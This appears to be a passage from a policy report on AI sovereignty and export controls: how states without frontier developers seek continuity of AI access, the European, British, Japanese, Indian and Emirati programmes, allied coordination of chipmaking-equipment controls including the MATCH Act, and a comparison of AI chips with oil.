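Part of the apparent steadiness also comes from the breadth of the doctrine. A concept of security that covers 20 fields can justify admitting the H200 because Chinese developers need compute, or refusing it because Huawei needs customers, so neither decision would contradict it. China may also look steadier than the United States partly because its officials argue mostly in private and the public learns of their decisions from anonymous sources, whereas American officials contradict each other in front of Congress.

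## What states without frontier developers seek to protect

The main security interest of states without frontier developers is continuity, meaning access to AI that another government cannot suddenly withdraw. When a hospital in Lyon or a ministry in Nairobi uses a frontier model, it relies on a foreign company that has to obey its home government. China can try to replace the foreign chips it might lose, but few other governments have the money, engineers or factories to do that.

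A state can maintain continuity with a weaker model that stays available, but not with a stronger one that could suddenly disappear.

### Reactions to the June cut-off

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed American allies that such a withdrawal could happen. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the users who lost access. To regain access, the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

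At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Macron led talks with other leaders and AI executives about getting access to the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The talks were inconclusive, and RUSI adds that the leaders did not discuss the directive itself.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued against reading the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intent, since the letter singled out no ally and Anthropic cut off Americans too. But a hospital loses the model whatever the intent, so a government that wants uninterrupted access has to prepare for the side effects of disputes in Washington as well as for measures aimed at its own country.

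### What a state can control

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* uses "sovereign AI" for government-backed projects that serve national strategic interests and put substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. This definition doesn't require self-sufficiency, so a project can meet it while running entirely on American chips. No country is self-sufficient in AI, and even the United States imports chips and chipmaking equipment.

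Assessing a state's control separately at each layer is more useful: chips, data centers, model weights, data and model testing. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, for example, has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The emirate's government sponsors it and keeps sensitive data inside the emirate. But the American company Oracle operates the cloud, so an American order to Oracle could plausibly stop the service, regardless of the data center's location.

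A.X K1 gives South Korea control over a model but not over the supply of chips used to train it. A group led by SK Telecom trained the model from scratch with government support and published it in December 2025. Training used up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. The United States could block further chip sales to SK Telecom, but the installed chips would keep working and nobody could recall the published weights.

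The Korean model is well behind the frontier. Only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters are active at a time, and its training text came to about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24

That is about a fiftieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Control of data does not keep a service running, but it can stop a foreign supplier from reading tax or medical records. Testing tells a government whether its substitute model can do the work. Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of sovereignty that a state with little AI industry can afford:

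| Form | What the state gets | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic hardware that runs open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Data and governance | Control of data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
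| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Markets that neglect local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing and people who can run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

The costs are order-of-magnitude estimates. Only the inference row deals directly with continuity, and running a model takes hardware as well as a downloaded file. Moonshot recommends serving Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which would fill eight typical servers. A government that used the model heavily would need several such sets.

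### The European package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the directive, the European Commission proposed a technological sovereignty package. Its main text on AI, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), warns of "operational discontinuity" if unilateral decisions by foreign actors disrupt a service. It reports that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

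Under the proposal, member states would assess which public services need protection and match them to one of four levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* gives the main condition for each:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from non-EU countries.
3. The service meets criteria on EU ownership, control and staff.
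4. The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from outside the EU.

An American company's data center in Frankfurt could presumably meet the first condition, but that would not stop the US government from ordering the company to cut off service. Protection against such a cut-off begins with the second condition. If the fourth condition also covers chips, no large AI service in Europe could meet it soon.

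The Commission justifies these rules partly as protection of public order. Its argument resembles the one the Court of Justice accepted in *Campus Oil*, that a country cannot keep essential services running without certain supplies. The proposal also has an industrial aim, to help European cloud companies win public contracts. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

The package's hardware counterpart is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centers whose computing time the EU and 18 member states would buy jointly. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of expected private investment. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, so the gigafactories would reduce dependence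 on American cloud providers while still relying on American chips.

The committed funding is much smaller than the headline figure. Up to four projects can each receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second, and up to three larger ones can receive twice those amounts. The total is at most €5 billion, with only €1 billion in the first phase. The rest depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which politicians have not yet settled, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts quoted there also doubt that enough companies want to rent chips to train their own models.

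Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were due on 12 November 2026. Bidders for the larger projects now have until 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). EuroHPC JU, the EU body that runs the tender, moved the deadline for the smaller ones to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" and hoped to start the projects within a year (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026).

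### Britain, Japan, India and the Emirates

The United Kingdom has strong AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own, since Google's parent company owns the London-founded DeepMind. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI companies. Its main public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

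RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both "fully sovereign" and "frontier" seem overstated, given Britain's limited hardware and Thales UK's French ownership. Britain is better placed to evaluate models. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models itself, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the Americans gave officials a measurement of how much an open-weight substitute can do.

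Japan passed a law to secure its supply of semiconductors and cloud software before most other states did. Its Economic Security Promotion Act of May 2022 lets the government designate products essential to the population or economy and subsidise companies that secure their supply. The first list, from December 2022, included semiconductors and cloud software. Under the law, the trade ministry agreed in 2023 to pay ¥6.8 billion, about half the cost, towards an AI computing cluster that the Japanese company Sakura Internet equipped with Nvidia chips. The law also lets officials review important equipment before power companies, banks and other operators of core infrastructure install it.

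India spends less and concentrates on applying AI. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for subsidised computing, models and data. Government-supported models from the company Sarvam work in Indian languages and are used in schools and clinics. One Indian supercomputer uses American chips and has Emirati financing.

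The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it publishes its own open-weight Falcon models. It also accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the Indian and Emirati cases that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China.

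### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), first published in April, leaves out the United States and China and lists other countries' projects if they pass three tests:

1. A government supports the project both on paper, for example in a law or contract, and with money, land, computing time or something similar.
2. It has said that it wants domestic AI capacity for security, economic or cultural reasons.
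3. The public contribution is at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. If the budget is secret, the researchers judge the project by its scale.

Infrastructure must also be located in the country or region that claims it. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the index held 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, but 40% of those countries had only one project.

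CNAS says that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. This figure is somewhat old, as it comes from Epoch AI's June 2025 data on the location of known large systems. Outside those two countries, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, though these totals mix announced investment with money already spent.

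More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but that probably overstates the growth in independence. CNAS counts a chip supplier as a partner even without a formal partnership, and finds it hard to envision any compute project outside China that avoids American technology, so many of the 37% presumably just have undisclosed chip suppliers.

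Governments have made more progress with models. By June 2026 the index included 21 models trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for K3. Smaller models can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

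### Why Europe built Galileo

Allies of the United States faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The American military ran GPS and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. It could still deny the service in a crisis after that. European ships, aircraft and phone networks were coming to depend on a signal that a foreign military controlled.

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defense secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object that signals from Galileo, Europe's planned satellite navigation system, could interfere with military GPS. EU governments approved Galileo in March 2002, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004. In 2007 the United States announced that its next GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal, but Europe kept building Galileo. Governments wanted the system partly for security and partly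 to create work for European space companies.

EU budgets for 2007 to 2027 set aside about €19.5 billion for Galileo and EGNOS, a companion system that corrects GPS signals. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, nearly fifteen years after its approval. Private companies were supposed to pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, but GPS was free, so nobody could be sure how much revenue Galileo would earn. The negotiations collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers covered the whole cost. The gigafactory plan relies on private investors for the same share and also faces doubts about demand. If the plan follows this precedent, public spending on it will rise or the project will shrink.

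Woodward and Rogoyski consider Galileo a close parallel to AI, and they expect friendly states to duplicate American AI because no assurance is ever fully credible. The growth of the CNAS index fits that prediction. The parallel is weaker on how long the investment lasts. A navigation satellite from 2016 is still useful ten years later, so Europe could catch up once and then maintain its system. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that caught up once would soon fall behind again. Galileo is therefore evidence that governments will pay for a fallback, but weaker evidence that they can match the leader.

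Britain's experience with Galileo also shows the risk of relying on shared projects. Britain helped pay for the system, then lost access to the encrypted government service when it left the EU. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. A country that relies on a gigafactory in a neighbouring state could lose access too.

### Accepting dependence or paying for a fallback

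Depending on foreign providers has advantages. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion. American services are available now, while a gigafactory may take up to 18 months to open after its builders sign the contract. Capacity is scarce in the meantime. Raconteur reports that the price of renting an Nvidia chip rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in the months after October 2025. Rules that exclude foreign providers leave European developers with fewer suppliers.

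Suppliers also need the revenue from foreign customers. American developers earn a growing amount abroad and would lose business to rivals if they became unreliable. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services.

These incentives are strong, but they did not keep Fable 5 running in June. A lawsuit would have been little help to a hospital during an eighteen-day outage, because courts rarely work that fast. The supplier's need for revenue discourages it from making decisions that harm its customers, but gives them much less protection from decisions its government makes.

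Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keeping an open-weight model on domestic hardware. Operators should store the weights locally and practise switching to that model. Using suppliers from different countries is awkward for American allies because the only producer country besides the United States is China, and few European defence ministries would send their requests to servers there.

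Even at $200 million, an open-weight fallback model on domestic hardware would cost about half a percent as much as a one-gigawatt data center. It could handle much routine cyber defence, such as sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to repair first, but it would be less useful against an attacker with a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski also think that a poor state almost certainly gains more from basic security, such as installing software updates promptly, than from training a model.

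For most states, the sensible course is to use American models and pay for a tested fallback for services that cannot stop. Ordinary businesses would still be exposed, because hardware sized for hospitals and ministries could not also serve a whole economy. Woodward and Rogoyski think the remaining risk to a country as well equipped as Britain is mainly diplomatic, because it still lacks an assurance from the US government.

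## How allies coordinate controls, and where their interests part

The United States depends on its allies too, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan sell the machines, memory and manufacturing that China would need to make more of its own AI chips. An American ban achieves little if those companies keep selling to China.

In a hypothetical case, companies in each of three countries, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can make 40 etching machines a year. A chipmaker in a fourth country wants 40 a year and buys them all from Alder for $50 million each. Then Alder's government bans the sales.

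1. If the companies in Birch and Cedar fill the order, they share the $2 billion a year that Alder's company used to earn. The chipmaker loses nothing, apart from the trouble of adapting its factory.
2. If Birch joins the ban, Cedar's company gets the whole $2 billion. The chipmaker still has its 40 machines.
3. If Cedar joins as well, the chipmaker gets none.

The ban has almost no effect until the last supplier joins, and staying out becomes more profitable with every country that joins. But suppose all the machines need a laser that only Alder makes. Alder could then forbid companies from using its laser in any machine for that chipmaker, without the other governments' consent. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States this kind of power, at least until its allies' companies can build machines without American parts and technology.

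Etching machines resemble the basic example, because Tokyo Electron competes with American companies such as Applied Materials. Lithography is closer to the version with the laser. No American company makes advanced lithography machines, but ASML's machines contain American components, including light sources from its San Diego factory.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China, and any one member could block an exception.

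COCOM was not based on a treaty, and its members disagreed early. They applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain dropped the stricter rules because it wanted the trade. Most of the other members followed. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines and the controllers to run them, which could be used to make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded by banning the two companies' products from the American market for three years.

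COCOM closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Members agree on a list of dual-use goods and arms, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Its founding document says the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states. A chip embargo on China would therefore have been hard to fit into Wassenaar even if every member had wanted one.

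Changing the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control list requires consensus among its members, including Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments were trying to deny it technology while it could block any addition to the list. Some of them began to adopt near-identical national controls instead, for example on quantum computers and chipmaking technology. In September 2024 the United States offered licence exemptions to countries that had done so. A small group can act faster, but if it leaves out a supplier, buyers may still be able to get the technology there.

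### The Dutch and Japanese controls

ASML's most advanced machines, which use EUV light, were already on the Wassenaar list when a Chinese customer ordered one. During the first Trump administration, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump newsletter Amuse on X, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped.

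The list did not include the next best machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print through a thin layer of water, a method called immersion. The Chinese foundry SMIC uses them widely on its 7-nanometre production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In October 2022 the United States stopped its own equipment makers from supplying China's advanced factories. In January 2023 it reached an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan.

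The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in March 2023 that national and international security required new export licences. She said the aims were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The licence requirement took effect that September and covered the newer immersion lithography machines and some deposition equipment. Its legal basis was the public security ground in the EU's dual-use regulation.

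Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list in July 2023. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the aim was to prevent military use and that Japan, as a country with advanced technology, was meeting its responsibility for international peace and stability. He also said the measure was not directed at any particular country.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules. Officials target it when they review licence applications. Japan, for example, simplified the procedure for exports to 42 countries and regions, but not to China. Neutral wording fits the Wassenaar principle that controls should not be directed against any state, and it is easier to defend in a trade dispute. Ministers may also have hoped that it would limit retaliation, but three days after the Dutch published their regulation, China announced that it would require licences for gallium and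 germanium exports.

Dutch and American aims also differ. Schreinemacher wanted to preserve a Dutch lead, and a rule that hurts ASML more than its competitors could weaken that lead even while it strengthens the American one.

The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some exports of two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for both, so licence applications went to The Hague instead of Washington. Three months later the United States exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from its new foreign direct product rules, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

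### Ranking the allies

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided chip buyers into three groups according to how much the United States trusted them. It also controlled model weights.

- Eighteen partners could generally buy without a licence once they had certified that they met certain conditions: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
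- The embargoed D:5 countries and Macau kept the existing strict rules.
- Every other country had a quota of 790 million aggregate TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s over the three years. Small orders did not count towards it, and data centers that accepted strict security conditions could get more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the 18 partners because they had measures against diversion and their companies were in a position to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion is fairly concrete, but the second is hard to check, and officials did not publish a score for any country.

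The capped group included Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 member states. Poland was one of the 17, although it spends a larger share of its national income on defence than almost any other NATO member. Polish ministers protested, and the European Commission said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The Commission also had a practical objection, because the EU is a single market. The Diffusion Rule classified companies by where they and their parents had their headquarters, so a Polish company's German subsidiary did not qualify as German. A French cloud company that bought chips under the exemption had to certify that it would not rent a Polish customer enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. EU law is generally meant to remove such distinctions between member states.

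Chips can leak through a country with weak customs checks even if its government is loyal, so there was a case for treating some allies differently from others. But a fixed quota was a crude way to do it, because it limited a careful Polish university and a careless reseller alike, at least until they obtained special status. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

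### Deals and declarations

The administration then negotiated with countries one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed on a plan for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that autumn it signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program to promote the complete packages that the AI Action Plan called for. Groups of companies propose the packages, and the government can support those it selects with loans and diplomacy. Exporters still need any licence required by law.

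The main multilateral project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, comparing computing power to the oil of the last century. The first signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By August 2026, 25 countries had signed, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The later signatories are Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Italy, Kazakhstan, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Portugal, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. The EU has also signed. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, take part but are not signatories.

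The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Its signatories favour reducing "excessive dependencies", investing jointly in minerals, chips and data centres, and cooperating against dumping. On export controls, they only recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each country with its own list. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Six months after Britain and Japan signed, the June 2026 directive cut off all foreigners, including British and Japanese citizens, from Anthropic's two models.

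On 15 November 2026 ten participants, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), uses "super intelligence" for AI because Trump has ordered the US government to do so. The ten defined sensitive technologies as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. They called protecting them a "shared endeavor" and proposed five working groups. No EU country signed, and the ten did not agree on a list of goods or name the hostile actors.

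In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. It may well be useful for investment in mines and factories. It does not solve the problem of the last supplier, because a member can sign all of the group's agreements and still sell what others restrict.

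### Nexperia

The Dutch government has also used security powers to protect supplies at home. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that cars need in large numbers. It has belonged since 2019 to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a never-before-used 1952 law on the availability of goods so that he could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious management failings and a danger that Europe would lose the company's knowledge and production. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia managers.

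Most of the chips that Nexperia makes in Europe go to China for packaging. On 4 October the Chinese government stopped Nexperia's exports from China, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short of chips. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after China began letting shipments out.

The American role is disputed. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid a planned rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. The bureau issued the rule on 29 September, the day before Karremans acted. He denied acting under American pressure.

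Whatever the influence, his stated interest was ordinary supply security for European industry, which has little to do with denying AI chips to the PLA. He feared that a Chinese owner would gradually move production out of Europe's reach. His order addressed that danger but gave China a reason to stop deliveries immediately, and the shortage he wanted to prevent began within weeks.

### Whether the allies share the interest

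American officials often speak of a common interest in keeping advanced technology from China. The five countries most important to the chip supply chain share that interest, but they weigh it against different concerns.

| Country | Most pressing threat | Commercial exposure to China | Legal ground for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China's armed forces and the loss of a technological lead | Sales by Nvidia and equipment makers | National security and foreign policy, under the Export Control Reform Act |
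| Netherlands | Russia | About 20% of ASML's expected 2026 sales | Public security, under the EU dual-use regulation |
| Japan | China and North Korea, and Chinese mineral cut-offs | About two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | International peace and security, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| South Korea | North Korea | Large Samsung and SK Hynix memory factories in China | International peace and national security, under the Foreign Trade Act |
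| Taiwan | Attack or blockade by China | A major export market and a TSMC factory in Nanjing | National security controls on strategic high-tech goods, under the Foreign Trade Act |

Taiwan has the most to fear from a stronger PLA, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list. But its interests differ from America's over where chips are made. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in 2025 that American factories should make half of the chips Americans need, Taiwan's government refused to agree. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their factories helps protect them.

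American controls meant to weaken Chinese chipmakers could also damage the factories that companies from South Korea, a US ally, run in China, because those factories need American tools. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their Chinese factories, and it later replaced this with annual approvals.

Europe's primary security problem is Russia, and the American government's accommodating attitude to Moscow arouses suspicion there, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). A Dutch government can still want to keep its chipmaking machines out of Chinese weapons programmes, but it has less reason to give up billions of euros in sales to lengthen an American lead, especially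 if it doubts American help against Russia.

The five allied governments share a narrow interest in denying advanced tools to the Chinese military. Much of their disagreement is about the civilian factories that might help it indirectly.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to settle that disagreement by law. They introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026, and its sponsors are now trying to attach it to the annual defence bill. Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out a House version from June:

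1. Within 90 days, officials list the machines that no country of concern makes in comparable quality and quantity, and the factories that make advanced chips in those countries.
2. Diplomats ask the allies that supply such machines to stop selling them to China as a whole, and to restrict all sales and servicing for the listed factories. Allied rules may differ in form if they have the "same practical effect".
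3. Within 240 days, officials either certify that every such ally has complied or give Congress the names of those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to equipment from the named countries. It can claim authority over a machine with any controlled American content at all.
5. It may lift those controls when the ally complies, and must bring them back if the ally later weakens its rules.

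The ban on machines would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, sparing Samsung and SK Hynix some of the damage. The Senate version has a shorter deadline of 150 days, which could be extended by 90 days, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

The case for coercion starts from the gap between American and allied rules. FDD Action (2026), a Washington group that favours a hard line on China, argues that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines through that gap. The chipmakers use these machines to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several steps. When an American company loses a sale to a Japanese one, it loses revenue without any security benefit, as in the first outcome of the invented example. A deadline for everyone also removes each ally's fear of being the only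 one to give up the business.

The restriction on servicing is probably the most effective part of the bill. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML systems operate in China and that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would come too late to stop that expansion. But without ASML's engineers to service the machines, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

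The MATCH Act's sponsors also have commercial reasons for it. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that the current rules put "American companies last", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The House text forbids officials to extend the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors. Equal treatment is a fair demand, but this clause protects American firms from Dutch and Japanese competitors, which is a separate aim from keeping machines from the PLA.

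The Dutch object mainly to the method. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own security policy and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a letter from his cabinet to Congress. He spoke of a shared interest in keeping companies like ASML in liberal economies, but called it fundamentally wrong for Washington to intervene in foreign companies (Omroep Brabant, *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*).

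European politicians also see a double standard, since the United States would ban Dutch machines while letting Nvidia sell chips to China. One argument for the difference is that a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make chips for many years, so a government that wants to keep China dependent on American chips has to deny it the machines. But under that policy Nvidia gains sales while ASML loses them. IO+ estimates that a full servicing ban would cost ASML 14% to 15% of its revenue, or nearly €5 billion a year at the 2025 level.

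ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that the MATCH Act would make China develop its own chipmaking machines faster. This is likely, but China would keep pursuing self-sufficiency without the bill. A greater danger for Washington is that allied companies will replace their American components, which would remove the legal basis for American control. Replacing them would take years in something as complicated as a lithography machine.

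Amuse on X objects that a fixed deadline would weaken Trump as a negotiator, because under current law he need only seek matching allied controls "to the extent possible". The newsletter cites the two older ASML machines that moved to Dutch licensing in 2024 as proof that flexibility works. But the United States had claimed control of those machines first, so the case supports pressure at least as well. It suggests that the Dutch will accept limited pressure when they can write the resulting rule themselves.

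Broader American pressure on allies has failed before. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. The United States has a stronger position in chipmaking, but its own chip factories cannot do without ASML. The European Commission and several large EU states now back the Dutch, and Brussels is considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Jetten declined to say whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, but said his government had to be prepared for everything.

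## How AI supply chains differ from energy markets

Oil exporters once used oil as Jetten's government might use ASML's machines. Officials in several countries now compare computing power with oil, as the State Department did when it launched Pax Silica. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Britain's technology secretary, Kendall (2026), called AI the "defining currency" of the age, as navies, railways and power grids had been in theirs. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already rejected the comparison with oil as too modest, according to Gordon (2024), in *Singapore’s minister says AI is not the new oil—it’s way better*.

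Governments have fifty years of experience with oil shortages. They keep reserves, release them together and help each other find supplies. Whether they should copy these arrangements for AI depends on how similar AI supply chains are to the oil market.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defends the comparison with energy on four grounds. Compute is valuable to companies and armies, a few countries and companies hold most of it, governments can withhold it, and it is scarce. A flagship Nvidia processor costs three times as much as five years earlier, even after inflation. These points are fair and explain why a government would want to control compute, but they do little to explain what happens to a country that loses its supply.

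### Barrels and chips

A refinery that loses its usual crude can run on another country's with some adjustment, but an AI developer that loses access to Nvidia's chips has to adapt its software to a different chip design. This is part of why DeepSeek's move to Huawei hardware delayed its next model. Customers of a finished model can switch more easily, as long as another model is good enough for the job.

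Buyers of AI chips have fewer suppliers to choose from than oil buyers do. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, so a customer who switches designers may still depend on the same factories. Ownership of the chips is also becoming more concentrated. Kendall said that five companies controlled 70% of AI compute, up from around 60% a year before.

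Oil has something close to a world price, so an exporter that withholds oil raises the price for its allies too. AI chips have no such price, and when the United States keeps a chip from a Chinese buyer during a shortage, an American or Japanese customer may get it sooner. Allied buyers therefore have less reason to oppose a chip embargo than an oil embargo, although allied sellers such as ASML have plenty of reason to oppose a chip embargo.

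Oil also stays useful in storage longer than AI chips do. A barrel stored in a salt cavern for three years burns about as well as a new one. The computing speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled about every 17 months, so a new chip stored for 17 months would then be about half as fast as the latest model.

New chip supply takes years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that the factory had made its first Nvidia AI chip by October 2025, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Mickle also cites an industry forecast that the United States will make 10% of the world's chips in 2030, about the same share as in 2020, despite some $200 billion of spending. New oilfields are also slow to develop, but oil producers often have idle wells or a second pipeline.

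Finally, a chipmaker's power comes from know-how, which competitors can learn and engineers can take to another employer, while an oil exporter's power comes from deposits that no competitor can copy. But know-how is harder than oil to capture by force. Japan seized oilfields in the Dutch East Indies in 1942 and got many of them working again. An army that seized TSMC's factories would need the cooperation of their engineers, as well as parts and servicing from countries alarmed by the seizure.

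### Stocks and flows

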